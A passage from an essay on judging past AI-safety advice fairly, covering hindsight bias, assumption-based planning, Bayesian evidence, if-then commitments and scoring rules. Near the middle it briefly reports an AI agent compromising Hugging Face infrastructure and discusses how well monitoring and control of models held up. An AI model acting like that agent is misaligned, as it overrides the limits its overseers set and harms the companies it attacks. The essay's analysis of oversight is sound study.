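Outcomes are not irrelevant, however. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be a clue to something that the decider knew and the grader does not. Suppose that half of AI companies test their models carefully and have a 2% chance of a serious accident, while the other half test carelessly and have a 20% chance. If a company has an accident, the probability that it was careless rises from 50% to

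0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) ≈ 91%

An inquiry would be sensible, but if the inquiry finds complete records of careful testing, the accident is no longer evidence of carelessness. By the same reasoning, a company that has no accident gets little credit, because the probability that it was careless falls only from 50% to 45%.

Baron and Hershey's experiments ruled out this kind of inference by giving people everything the decider knew, but not every study does this. Lipshitz (1995) reports in *Judgment by Outcomes* that Hershey and Baron later criticised other research for failing to show that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz replied that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias.

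An outcome can also reveal what the decision-maker should have known. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes a physician who misses a tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A later X-ray shows the tumour clearly. This doesn't prove that the tumour was visible in the earlier image, but it gives other doctors a reason to look at that image again. If a specialist who has seen only the earlier image finds the tumour, the first physician probably should have found it too.

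Likewise, what people have learned by 2026 helps a grader judge whether anyone should still follow a playbook's advice from 2023. When the question is whether the advice was good in 2023, that knowledge is relevant only if it leads the grader to evidence the author could have found then.

People can also use outcomes to correct their estimates of the odds if similar situations come up repeatedly. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars just like the British campaign in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. After another Gurkha victory, the judge can properly raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha win above 50%. This hardly works for one-off events. Fischhoff's example is a claim that there was a 7% chance of nuclear war in the 1960s. Nobody can prove it wrong, because the absence of a war rules out only an estimate of 100%.

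### Excuses and valid points

Authors can soften the verdict on their own failed forecasts. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from nearly 300 political experts. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes how they defended themselves when they were wrong. Some argued that they had been *almost right*. For example, Quebec did not leave Canada, but the 1995 independence referendum failed by only about one percentage point. Some said that *only the timing was off* and the event would still happen. Others said they had made *the right mistake*, such as overrating the Soviet threat when underrating it would have been more dangerous. Experts also said that the conditions they had assumed never arose, that an outside shock had upset a sound analysis, that something unlikely had happened, or that nobody can forecast politics.

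Any of these can be true, but experts mostly used them after a failure and seldom volunteered that a successful forecast had been almost wrong. So a grader should ask whether the author would accept the same argument against a forecast that succeeded.

| Defence | When it is a valid point | When it is an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost right" | Independent evidence, such as a vote count, shows a near miss | The author claims full credit for successes that were just as close |
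| "Only the timing was off" | The advice would have been the same for a later date, and the author now sets a new deadline | The advice depended on the date, or the deadline keeps moving |
| "The right mistake" | The author explained beforehand why one error would cost more than the other | The costs first come up after the failure, or the author uses them to defend a probability |

"The right mistake" is an especially common defence in arguments about safety, and it can be a very good defence of an action, but not of the estimate behind it. The safeguard in the earlier example costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20, so it is worth buying whenever the chance of the loss is above 5%. An adviser who recommended it because they put the chance at 90%, when 10% was reasonable, still gave good advice, because 10% is also above 5%, but their estimate was much too high.

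Tetlock also checked whether experts changed their minds enough when they lost. He asked them in advance how likely an event was if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. Bayes's rule then gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance under own view / chance under rival view)

Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her own view, which is odds of 4 to 1. She gives an event a 20% chance if she is right and an 80% chance if her rival is right. If the event happens, her new odds should be 4 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 1, so her confidence should fall to 50%. Experts who had been wrong generally lowered their confidence less than their own numbers required. If the author of a playbook writes down two such conditional probabilities at the start, a failure is much harder to explain away later.

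### Which remedies work

Warning graders about hindsight bias is close to useless. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on the field, reports that warnings have no discernible effect. It says only that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives "might help".

For advice published in June 2023, that reconstruction would mean collecting the test results, laws, company policies and forecasts that people could read that month. The author's memory is a poor substitute for these records. Just before Richard Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. When asked to recall their estimates weeks or months later, the same people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

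Critics who wrote at the time are useful because the result could not have influenced their objections. This remedy is supported more by common sense than by experiments, though, and it is easy to misuse. A large enough debate will include somebody who turned out to be right. A grader who picks out that person and ignores the critics who erred in the other direction is still using the outcome to select the evidence. Choosing critics by a rule, such as including all replies published in the first year, would be fairer.

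The remedy with the best evidence is to explain how things could have gone otherwise. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which physicians read about a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Some also had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true, which reduced their hindsight bias but did not eliminate it.

But listing too many alternatives can backfire. In other experiments, people who had to think of ten ways that things could have gone differently found it hard, and took the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome was bound to happen. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three. An alternative can also backfire if it supplies a neat cause. Thinking that an athlete would have won if she had trained harder can make her defeat look more predictable, because it explains why she lost.

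Hiding the outcome should work best, because graders can't be biased by something they don't know. Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which peer reviewers each read one of two manuscripts that were identical except for their results. More reviewers recommended publishing the version with positive results. Some journals avoid this bias by reviewing a study's methods before the results exist.

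This is harder with AI playbooks, since anyone qualified to grade one has probably followed the news. A team could still give outsiders a file of the evidence available when the playbook was written, without the author's name, and ask them how sensible the advice looks. Experts could grade recommendations in the same way when the results are obscure or still unknown. If every suitable grader knows the outcome, they can at least write down the author's reasons before giving a rating. Aiyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions reduced outcome bias.

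### Why an AI grader cannot just forget

Knowing the outcome can also distort an AI model's verdict, even though the model can read a whole archive and follow instructions. A language model learns by adjusting a huge set of internal numbers until it predicts its training text well. If that text runs to 2026, the events of 2024 and 2025 have helped shape the same numbers the model uses for everything else. Telling the model to judge a document as of June 2023 does not remove their influence, and amounts to the instruction Fischhoff gave his 80 students. The model may avoid mentioning anything later than June 2023 and still treat the papers that became famous afterwards as the ones that mattered at the time.

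A better choice is a model whose training text ended before the advice came out. Such a model will usually be a weaker judge. Its developer may also have added newer material in later training, so the grader should first test it on subsequent events. The grader can also measure the bias by copying Fischhoff's design: make up a case, give the model several versions with different endings, and see how much its estimates change. Newer models are still useful for finding and dating documents, if someone sets the search rules beforehand.

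### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's timelines

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She estimated the computation needed to train such a system by comparing it with biological quantities, from what one human brain computes in a lifetime to what all animal brains computed during evolution. Her median estimate for its arrival was about 2050. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned about AI for many years, published a long attack on the method.

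Four years later, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy and its allies of having bad timelines and said that these "invalidly arrived-at beliefs were in control of funding". In the discussion that followed, he said that his earlier critique was clearly correct in retrospect and that the report's analysis was obviously wrong at the time.

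Those are separate claims that need separate evidence. AI progress since 2020 has made 2050 look much too late as a central estimate, but it can't show that the estimate was unreasonable in 2020. Hindsight bias would make the mistake seem obvious either way. Yudkowsky has better evidence than hindsight, since he published his objections a year before ChatGPT came out. But Cotra also had critics in the same circles who expected AI even later than she did, and her report argued against putting much weight on dates after 2100.

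Some of the report's assumptions can be checked without knowing what happened next. Cotra cited a study in which the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition had halved about every 16 months, and a colleague's view that older evidence from six fields suggested a halving time of 13 to 36 months. Yet for transformative AI she assumed a halving time of two years in three of her six scenarios, and of three years or more in the other three. A careful reader in 2020 could have asked why all six were longer than the study's 16 months, even granting that progress in image recognition might be unusually fast because it was a narrow task with many people working on it. A shorter halving time would have brought the forecast forward.

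The main reply to Yudkowsky was that work can move a debate forward even if it turns out to be wrong and its method wasn't easy to defend at the time. The chief example was Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. He recalled changing the numbers he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, people must be starting from their intuitions and choosing numbers to fit. Kokotajlo thought the influence had mostly run the other way, with his work on the model changing his intuitions. Another defender pointed out that Cotra had shortened her own timelines considerably within two years.

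"It was a useful step" could easily be another excuse, but Kokotajlo praised the report before ChatGPT appeared. He called it the best thing ever written on AI timelines, while arguing that it overestimated the computation needed. This is good evidence that the report helped at least one forecaster who expected AI much sooner.

This defence is weaker for Open Philanthropy, which Yudkowsky blames more than he blames Cotra. He said he might not have objected if the organisation had labelled the report as obviously wrong but perhaps worth building on. People still dispute how far the 2050 estimate guided its grants. One commenter, who had met staff briefly a few times, thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the organisation's attachment to particular views. A reader of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with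 Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously, but insisted on confidentiality because they feared that openness would draw people into AI who did not share their concern about the risk. If that memory is accurate, the published forecasts are an unreliable guide to what the people around the funder believed. Yudkowsky has a fairly good case against the report's numbers, but he would need grant records and internal memos from those years to show that the numbers determined the funding.

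## How can bad assumptions be told apart from bad luck?

A plan may fail because it rested on a false belief, because people carried it out badly, or because of an event that no reasonable planner would have expected. These failures look much the same from the outside, but each has a different lesson. The best starting point for telling them apart is a list of the planners' assumptions, preferably written before anyone knew the result.

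RAND, a US research institute that does much of its work for the military, developed a way to make such lists. US Army planners had been extrapolating current trends into a single most likely future, which stopped making sense when the Soviet empire collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out a different method in five steps.

1. List the important assumptions, which James Dewar later called "load-bearing". They may be stated or unstated.
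2. Find the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could overturn within the period the plan covers.
3. Define signposts, meaning events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption getting weaker or stronger.
4. Choose shaping actions, which usually try to keep an assumption true.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for the possibility that it fails anyway.

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the steps with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan depends on good weather, which is far from certain, and a forecast of rain is the signpost. If the car has been acting up, taking it to the repair shop is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

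Whether an assumption is load-bearing depends on the plan. The US Army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent a great deal preparing to, but it would have operated in much the same way without them, so RAND did not count that assumption as load-bearing. The Army's proposed doctrine would, however, be in serious trouble if its long-range weapons did not work well. The RAND team found 23 assumptions behind that doctrine, eight of them unstated. Unstated assumptions are harder to find and often more dangerous. In late 2000, Dewar's team suggested to a manufacturer's head of planning that the company was assuming the economic boom would continue. He seemed taken aback, and the market fell before the company had fully considered that the boom might end.

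### Using the list as an audit

RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's book, says that unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that an organisation's leaders did not anticipate or had forgotten they were making. So a list of assumptions written for planning can also help a grader find where the plan went wrong.

| What the grader finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A load-bearing assumption failed in a foreseeable way, and nobody had prepared for it | Bad assumption |
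| An assumption failed, but the planners had listed it and hedged against it | Good planning, even if the result was poor |
| The assumptions held, but people did not do what the plan required | Poor execution |
| An assumption failed because of something nobody could reasonably have foreseen | Bad luck |
| The assumptions held, people did their part, and the plan still failed | Bad luck, or an assumption missing from the list |

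The word "foreseeable" comes from Dewar and colleagues, who hold planners responsible for missing foreseeable events and leave it to leaders to decide how to respond. They also separate being right about the world from responding to it well. An army can judge its future enemies correctly and still adopt the wrong doctrine, so a grader should mark assumptions and responses separately.

The last row of the table is the hardest to judge. To know whether a failure was surprising, the grader needs some idea of how often the plan would fail even if every assumption held. Assumption-based planning doesn't supply this. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar deliberately leaves out "the world of no broken assumptions" because thinking about it tends to distract planners from what could go wrong.

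There is also little hard evidence that the method improves plans. Dewar admits that it is difficult to count the surprises the method has prevented. The 1993 report adds that even following one plan over time proves nothing about the method unless there is a competing plan to compare it with. The report instead relies on whether planners find the method useful, which is a weak test. The main reason to use the list as an audit is that a grader has to examine the assumptions somehow, and a written list makes it harder to skip the awkward ones.

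### How much one failure proves

Suppose that a plan has a 70% chance of success if its main assumption is sound and a 20% chance if it isn't. A grader who starts out thinking that the two are equally likely then sees the plan fail. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the assumption was sound is now

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 27%

So one failure is real evidence against the assumption, but there is still more than a one in four chance that the assumption was fine and the planners were unlucky. If three plans rest on the same assumption and fail independently, the chance falls much further:

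0.3³ / (0.3³ + 0.8³) ≈ 5%

This second calculation is wrong if the failures have a common cause. If a single election decides all three plans, they succeed or fail together, so the three failures count as one and the answer is still about 27%. If the election would have made the plans fail whether or not the assumption was sound, their failure is not evidence about the assumption, and the chance stays at 50%. But in that case the planners were also relying on a favorable election result, and the grader should list that as a separate assumption.

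The answer also depends on the two success rates, which the grader has to estimate. If a plan with an unsound assumption would still work half the time, one failure lowers the chance that the assumption was sound only to 38%, and three independent failures lower it to 18%. These rates, like the criteria for a verdict, are best written down before the grader looks at the results.

### The AI safety plan of 2024

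*Have we already lost?* (April 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reviewed the plan that its writer and many colleagues had been following two years earlier. The writer had helped to produce the original post on responsible scaling policies. As the writer understood it in mid-2024, the plan had three steps.

1. Buy time. The main tools were responsible scaling policies and agreed "red lines" for governments to enforce. A less popular alternative was for a careful company to get many months ahead of its rivals.
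2. Build AI systems that could make researchers two or three times as productive, and get useful work out of them safely. The safety techniques could be makeshift, as long as they worked on systems of that strength.
3. Turn the AI systems' work into technical and policy solutions. This step received the least thought, and many people hoped to "wing it".

The writer also listed the main assumptions behind the plan:

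- Nobody could halt AI development in the near future, but there might be enough political will for commitments to pause once the danger was clear.
- People had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without help from AI.
- They could get a lot of useful work from relatively weak AI systems, even with techniques that would fail on stronger ones.
- They could describe the technical problems well enough for AI to work on them.

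The list has an obvious weakness as an audit, because the writer drew it up after learning how much of the plan had gone wrong. One commenter also thought it described the plan of Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, rather than the whole field's. Karnofsky's June 2023 playbook is reassuring because it had already combined safety standards, a lead for a careful company and automated alignment research.

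The series reported five main reasons for pessimism. They can be sorted as follows, though other graders could reasonably disagree.

| What went wrong | Verdict | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments proved weak | Wrong assumption | Whether anyone tried hard enough to build political will |
| AI progressed faster than the plan allowed for | Wrong assumption, and an unstated one | Whether speed also helped, by making the risks more concrete |
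| Ambitious technical research had not paid off | Mostly bad luck, so far | Whether people chose the right projects |
| Anthropic came to employ most of the field's talent | A known risk of the plan, with too little hedging | Whether this was a failure at all |
| The US elected an administration opposed to "AI safety" | An unlucky event, with too little hedging | How much planners should have prepared for it |

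The verdict on commitments is the most disputed. The writer concluded that companies seemed unlikely to keep strict promises voluntarily, which counts against the first assumption. However, *the bottleneck is political will not research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about the problem. If so, the failure was partly one of execution, because people in the field had neglected an obvious shaping action.

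*The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) gives some evidence that more than voluntary commitments was possible. The campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 supported its campaign on binding regulation and the risk of extinction. But supporting a campaign is a much smaller commitment for a politician than passing a law, and most of the leading AI companies are outside British control. "Wrong assumption" still seems the best verdict, but not by a wide margin.

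The writer's list omits the assumption about speed, although a plan to buy time depends on how much time there is. By 2026 the writer thought nobody could rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. Planners could have foreseen that possibility in mid-2024, when Aschenbrenner was arguing that AI might match human researchers by 2027. The planners may have been right to think it unlikely, but they should have listed it.

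The research projects should be judged less harshly. The writer mentioned four kinds of ambitious work, including mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a neural network. Suppose a well-chosen project has a 10% chance of a major success and a badly chosen one has a 2% chance. Four independent projects will then all fail about 66% of the time if they were well chosen and 92% of the time if they were badly chosen. A grader who starts out 50% confident that the field chose well should still be 42% confident after four failures. It is also early to call the projects failures, because part of the plan was to prepare such work so that AI could do much more of it later.

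The plan itself had called for heavy investment in Anthropic. The writer thought the result was not clearly bad, but worried about what would happen if Anthropic was wrong about key questions or put profit first. The writer also said the field no longer really existed independently of Anthropic. A commenter called this an exaggeration, since there are many other AI safety organisations.

The 2024 US election is the best example of a failure that is easy to misclassify. The result was bad luck in the sense that nobody in AI safety could have done much to change it, but everyone knew the date, and either main candidate could plausibly win. Before the vote, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum had pointed out that a large part of Silicon Valley was openly supporting Donald Trump. A planner in mid-2024 could therefore have listed "the next administration will tolerate AI safety policy" as a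 vulnerable assumption and built more support among Republicans or abroad. The writer admitted that many of the policy plans had failed in ways that reflected poorly on their "naivete in 2024".

The five problems are also not independent of one another. The new administration revoked or opposed policies that the writer had counted as progress, made international cooperation harder, and may have made it easier for companies to weaken their promises. Rapid AI progress and Anthropic's growth are connected too, since both owe a lot to AI's commercial success. In the Bayesian test, the five problems might therefore count as only two or three independent pieces of evidence.

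### The poker argument

Some people doubt that trying to separate bad assumptions from bad luck can teach us much. *Playing in the dark*, an essay from June 2026, compares AI safety to poker. A strong professional's advantage over a competent player is about 5% of the money wagered, and the essay estimates that luck outweighs this difference for roughly the first 100,000 hands. AI safety is harder still, because it amounts to a single hand with higher variance, and many of its problems are political disputes with no technical solution. On this view, neither success nor failure is strong evidence about skill, and people can't tell when to change course or what to change to.

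The figure of 100,000 hands applies only to players who are nearly equal. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, analysed 456 million records of individual players' hands from online games. Using simulations, they estimated that skill starts to matter more than chance after about 1,500 hands. Their players ranged from very good to very bad, so the differences were easier to see. Weighted by hands played, the best tenth of players in the first six months won 5.1 big blinds (a standard forced bet) per 100 hands in the next six, while the worst tenth lost 5.9. In the same way, outcomes can distinguish a terrible safety strategy from a good one much sooner than they can distinguish two good ones, though a single outcome is still far less evidence than 1,500 hands.

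Estimates from the field suggest that the essay is right about the final outcome. In 2022, two forecasters analysed Karnofsky's scenario of Magma, the imaginary company about to build transformative AI. One of them put the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at 25%, and thought that a twofold change in the effort going into AI risk would shift the relative risk by about 3%. If doubling the effort cuts the risk by 3%, the risk falls from 75% to 72.75%, and the chance of survival rises from 25% to 27.25%. Survival would then favour the hypothesis that effort had doubled by a ratio of

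27.25 / 25 = 1.09

A grader who began with even odds would end up only 52% confident that effort had doubled. The grader would need to see about 1,500 independent histories for the expected difference between the two survival rates to be twice its standard error.

The ratio may be even smaller. The forecasters' worked example measured the change relative to the chance of survival, and asked what would happen if half the talent working on the problem disappeared. On that reading, the loss would reduce the chance of survival from 25% to 24.25%, a ratio of 1.03. The other forecaster, who gave 56% for survival and 0.4% for the effect of effort, would learn almost nothing about effort from the outcome. Even at the top of the first forecaster's range, where doubling the effort cuts the risk by 10%, the ratio is only 1.3.

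The outcome would be better evidence of how dangerous the situation had been. Survival was about 2.2 times as likely on the second forecaster's view as on the first's, so it would favour the second by that ratio. A single result can therefore be fairly informative about the size of the risk but nearly useless for judging the people who tried to reduce it.

### Evidence before the end

Poker researchers have a partial answer to luck, which is to stop relying on the final result alone. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced a method that removes much of the luck from a player's score:

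adjusted result = actual result − sum of (expected result after each lucky or unlucky event − expected result just before it)

Suppose two players have each put $50 into the pot, and one has an 80% chance of winning with one card to come. That player can expect to gain 0.8 × $50 − 0.2 × $50 = $30. If the player loses, the result is −$50, which is $80 worse than expected. Adding back that $80 of bad luck gives an adjusted result of $30. The adjusted result would also be $30 if the player had won.

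The full method also adjusts for the random choices of players whose strategy is known. Burch and colleagues report that it can cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests how well language models play, uses a version that makes 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000 ordinary ones. At that rate, about 3,300 hands would be enough to replace the essay's 100,000.

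Nobody can copy this calculation exactly for AI safety. In poker the chances of each card are known, so even a rough estimate of a position's value will not bias the average score. A grader of the 2024 plan would have to guess both the odds of the election and how much the result mattered. But the grader should still give planners who lost an election at even odds the same marks as planners who made identical choices and won it.

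Intermediate results can also provide far more evidence than the final one. Suppose a test of an assumption comes out well 80% of the time if the assumption is sound and 20% of the time if it isn't. One good result then favours "sound" by 4 to 1. If each survival favours "sound" by only 1.09 to 1, it would take about 16 independent survivals to provide as much evidence.

Several parts of the 2024 plan have been tested this way. In its third part, *Have we already lost?* argues that makeshift alignment and control techniques had worked on more capable models than some people expected. Models were bad at acting covertly with little prompting, the written reasoning of at least OpenAI's models was still useful for monitoring them, and nobody had seen an AI deliberately sabotage a lab's work. This supports the third assumption on the list, that people could get useful work from AI without a permanent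 solution. Anthropic had also caught up with OpenAI despite having less computing power, which many people doubted in 2024, but this is far short of the many-month lead that the plan's alternative route needed.

Good results like these count as evidence only if a rival theory predicted something else. A commenter made this point about the well-behaved models, which he thought were at best consistent with Kokotajlo's prediction. In *AI 2027*, the serious trouble starts with later, more capable systems. If both theories predict good behaviour from today's models, the ratio is close to 1, however many tests the models pass. The evidence has also changed since April. In an account quoted on LessWrong by the alignment researcher LawrenceC, OpenAI described an incident in which an AI agent compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A grader today should probably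 be less impressed by how well makeshift control has worked.

*Playing in the dark* uses the Vietnam War to argue against relying on intermediate measures at all. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, and his analysts tracked casualties, sorties and kill ratios, and the numbers improved while the US was losing. This is a good warning about choosing the wrong measure. Kill ratios showed how the fighting was going, but they couldn't test the war plan's assumption that heavy enough losses would make the enemy give up. A grader of AI safety work has to look for the same gap between doing well on a safety test and being safe.

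The essay recommends a broad portfolio of bets, which is sensible when nobody knows which will work, and more research into where the world stands on the path to safe AI. But it goes too far when it says that people cannot tell when to change course, because some signs are already clear. If a plan needs a government that is willing to regulate AI and voters elect one that isn't, the planners can tell that they need another plan without waiting to see how things turn out. Within months of the 2024 election, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum listed the new presidency, shorter timelines and other recent changes, and argued that together they made many existing governance strategies obsolete.

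## What can be said about "if X, do Y" when X never happened or Y was never done?

A failed plan gives a grader a result to examine, but advice for a situation that never arose does not, and advice that nobody took leaves only the results of doing something else. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the clearest form of such advice. An *if-then commitment* requires a developer to have safeguards Y in place if its AI model has capability X, and to delay the model's development or release if those safeguards are not ready.

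His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that can't meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

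The footnotes make this more precise than most playbook advice. The malicious person probably has a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A "substantial chance" might mean more than 10%. Karnofsky doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

He presents the commitment as a compromise between people who expect the capability soon and people who think it may never come, since both can accept the same rule. The rule contains no forecast that the trigger will occur, so a grader shouldn't mark it down if the trigger never does.

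### Three possible histories

| What happened | What a grader can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger never occurred | What it cost to prepare, and how good the tests for the trigger were | What would have happened at the tripwire, with or without the safeguards |
| The trigger occurred and the developer ignored the advice | What happened without the safeguards | What the safeguards would have achieved |
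| The trigger occurred and the developer followed the advice | What happened with the safeguards | What would have happened without them |

It can be hard to tell which row applies. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, which would let a developer stop complying if a rival outside the system is close to building a more capable model. A developer that uses the clause has followed the commitment as written without applying the safeguards, and a grader should record both facts.

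Some if-then commitments don't specify the "then" part. Karnofsky notes that Google DeepMind's 2024 framework left the company to decide case by case which safeguards a dangerous capability required. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company followed a rule like that.

Developers may also act early. Because tests are imprecise, a commitment can include a buffer that requires safeguards once tests suggest the tripwire is near. A company that adds safeguards at that point has followed the advice even if the model later proves harmless, because the trigger to grade is the test result, not the dangerous capability itself.

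### Why a false "if" earns no credit

In elementary logic, "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. This convention is useful in mathematics but doesn't work for judging forecasts. If no model ever reaches the tripwire, "if a model reaches it, the safeguards will hold" and "if a model reaches it, the safeguards will fail" both count as true.

The convention would also let authors build excellent records from unlikely triggers. Suppose a trigger has a 5% chance of occurring, and the safeguards would then have a 10% chance of holding. In the logician's sense, the claim "if the trigger occurs, the safeguards will hold" is false only if the trigger occurs and the safeguards fail. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, so the author would be counted as right 95.5% of the time, even though the safeguards would fail 90% of the time when the trigger occurred.

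Forecasting platforms avoid this by cancelling the question when its condition fails. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives an example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (futarchy is a proposal to choose policies by means of such markets). A contract pays $1 if Dynomight comes out against the sweetener aspartame by 2027, on condition that Dynomight gives up the pseudonym. Someone who buys it for 12 cents gets the 12 cents back if the condition fails. The buyer's expected profit is

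chance of the condition × (chance of the event if the condition holds − price)

If a bet is called off when its condition fails, its expected gain is zero when the price equals the conditional probability, however likely or unlikely the condition is. A grader can similarly give a conditional forecast a Brier score if its trigger occurs and void it otherwise. A voided forecast is neither a success nor a failure, but the grader should still report how many there were, because an author with 38 void claims out of forty has been tested on only two.

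### Scoring the parts

A conditional recommendation usually rests on several beliefs, and a grader can score some of them even if others are void. For example, an adviser might have said in 2024 that there was a 30% chance that a model would reach Karnofsky's tripwire by the end of 2026. She might have added that, if one did, the chance of a serious attack within a year would be 2% with the safeguards and 10% without them.

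Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a model will reach the tripwire. If one does, she puts the chance of an attack at 2% with the safeguards and 10% without them. If no model reaches the tripwire, her forecast of the trigger gets a Brier score of 0.3² = 0.09, and her forecasts about attacks are void. If a model does reach it, the trigger forecast scores 0.7² = 0.49, and the grader can also score the 2% forecast if the developer used the safeguards, or the 10% forecast if it did not. The grader can never score both, even though the whole case for the safeguards depends on the eight-point difference between them.

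A grader should also ask whether people could have recognised the trigger when it occurred. For the weapons tripwire, the ideal test would give novices equipment and the AI model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers either set participants similar laboratory tasks with a harmless material or quiz the model on chemistry and biology. In 2024, Karnofsky wrote that most tests were quick ones, like the quizzes, and were easier than the task that mattered. A model that fails an easier task probably can't do the harder one, but passing is much weaker evidence that it can.

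The tests can also mislead. A model might do better with different prompts, more training or extra tools, or it might pass by reciting memorised answers. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a given model has a tripwire capability. "The trigger never occurred" is therefore itself a judgement of probability. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having the capability, and the tests would detect it 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has the capability anyway is

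(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5%

After ten such models, with independent errors, there would be about a 42% chance that at least one had crossed the tripwire unnoticed.

Researchers can check the tests even if no model ever reaches the tripwire. Karnofsky describes experiments in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices by chat. He mainly wants the transcripts as material for quicker tests, but they could also show whether existing tests work, since a test that would not flag a real expert's help would also miss an equally capable AI.

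### How ordinary scoring rewards a lie

Voiding works as long as the forecast doesn't affect whether the condition holds. An adviser's forecast usually does affect it, so the adviser can gain by lying, as described in the first section. Suppose an adviser states the chance of success for each of two actions, A and B. The decision-maker takes the action with the higher forecast, scores that forecast, and voids the other.

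The expert knows that A succeeds 60% of the time and B 5% of the time. If she reports this honestly, the decision-maker takes A, and her expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she falsely reports A as 4%, the decision-maker takes B. Her forecast for B is accurate, so her expected penalty is only 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, about a fifth as large, but the chance of success falls from 60% to 5%.

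But her report also determines which forecast is scored. Even an honest forecaster expects a penalty of q(1 − q), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as the event becomes more predictable. An expert who cares only about her score will therefore steer people towards the action whose outcome is most predictable, even if that outcome is failure.

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the forecasts always lead to one definite choice, no scoring formula can make honesty about every action the expert's only best strategy. In their terms, no deterministic decision rule has a *strictly proper* scoring rule. Chen, Kash and colleagues give the intuition in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014). If two experts disagree only about an action that the decision-maker never takes, no result can show which of them is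 right, so neither has an incentive to be accurate about it.

Othman and Sandholm did find a partial remedy. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, describe a score that pays 2p − p² if the chosen action succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is the forecast for that action and higher is better. This turns out to be the ordinary Brier penalty plus a bonus of 1 for success:

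2p − p² = 1 − (1 − p)²

In the example, the expert now earns an average of 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 if she is honest and 0.05 − 0.0475 = 0.0025 if she lies. She has good reason to get A chosen and to describe it accurately. But she has no reason to be accurate about B, since she expects 0.36 whether she puts B's chance of success at 5% or 50%.

That limits what we can learn about a playbook from such incentives. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises a later result, from 2020, that when experts' reports drive the decision, a decision-maker can get them to reveal truthfully only the expected value of the recommended action. The decision-maker still doesn't know how much better that action is than the alternatives, which a safety adviser's case often depends on.

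The remedy also fails in a market where experts take turns revising a shared forecast and each is paid for improving on the previous version. The bonus for success is the same before and after a revision, so it cancels out. Chen and colleagues imagine a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If she says so, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and she expects to be paid for correcting the solar forecast.

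### How randomness restores honesty

Chen and Kash identified every scoring rule that makes honesty optimal, for any method of choosing an action, including random ones. They showed that a strictly proper score exists whenever every action always has some chance of being chosen. None exists if some action has no chance of being chosen and the expert could change her forecast for it without affecting the decision. Their paper left some cases between these two unsettled.

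Chen and colleagues show how to build such a score. The decision-maker chooses at random, usually favouring the better-looking action, and then divides the score by the chance that the chosen action had of being picked. If r(a) is that chance for action a, the expected penalty is

sum over all actions of r(a) × [penalty for a / r(a)] = sum of the penalties for all actions
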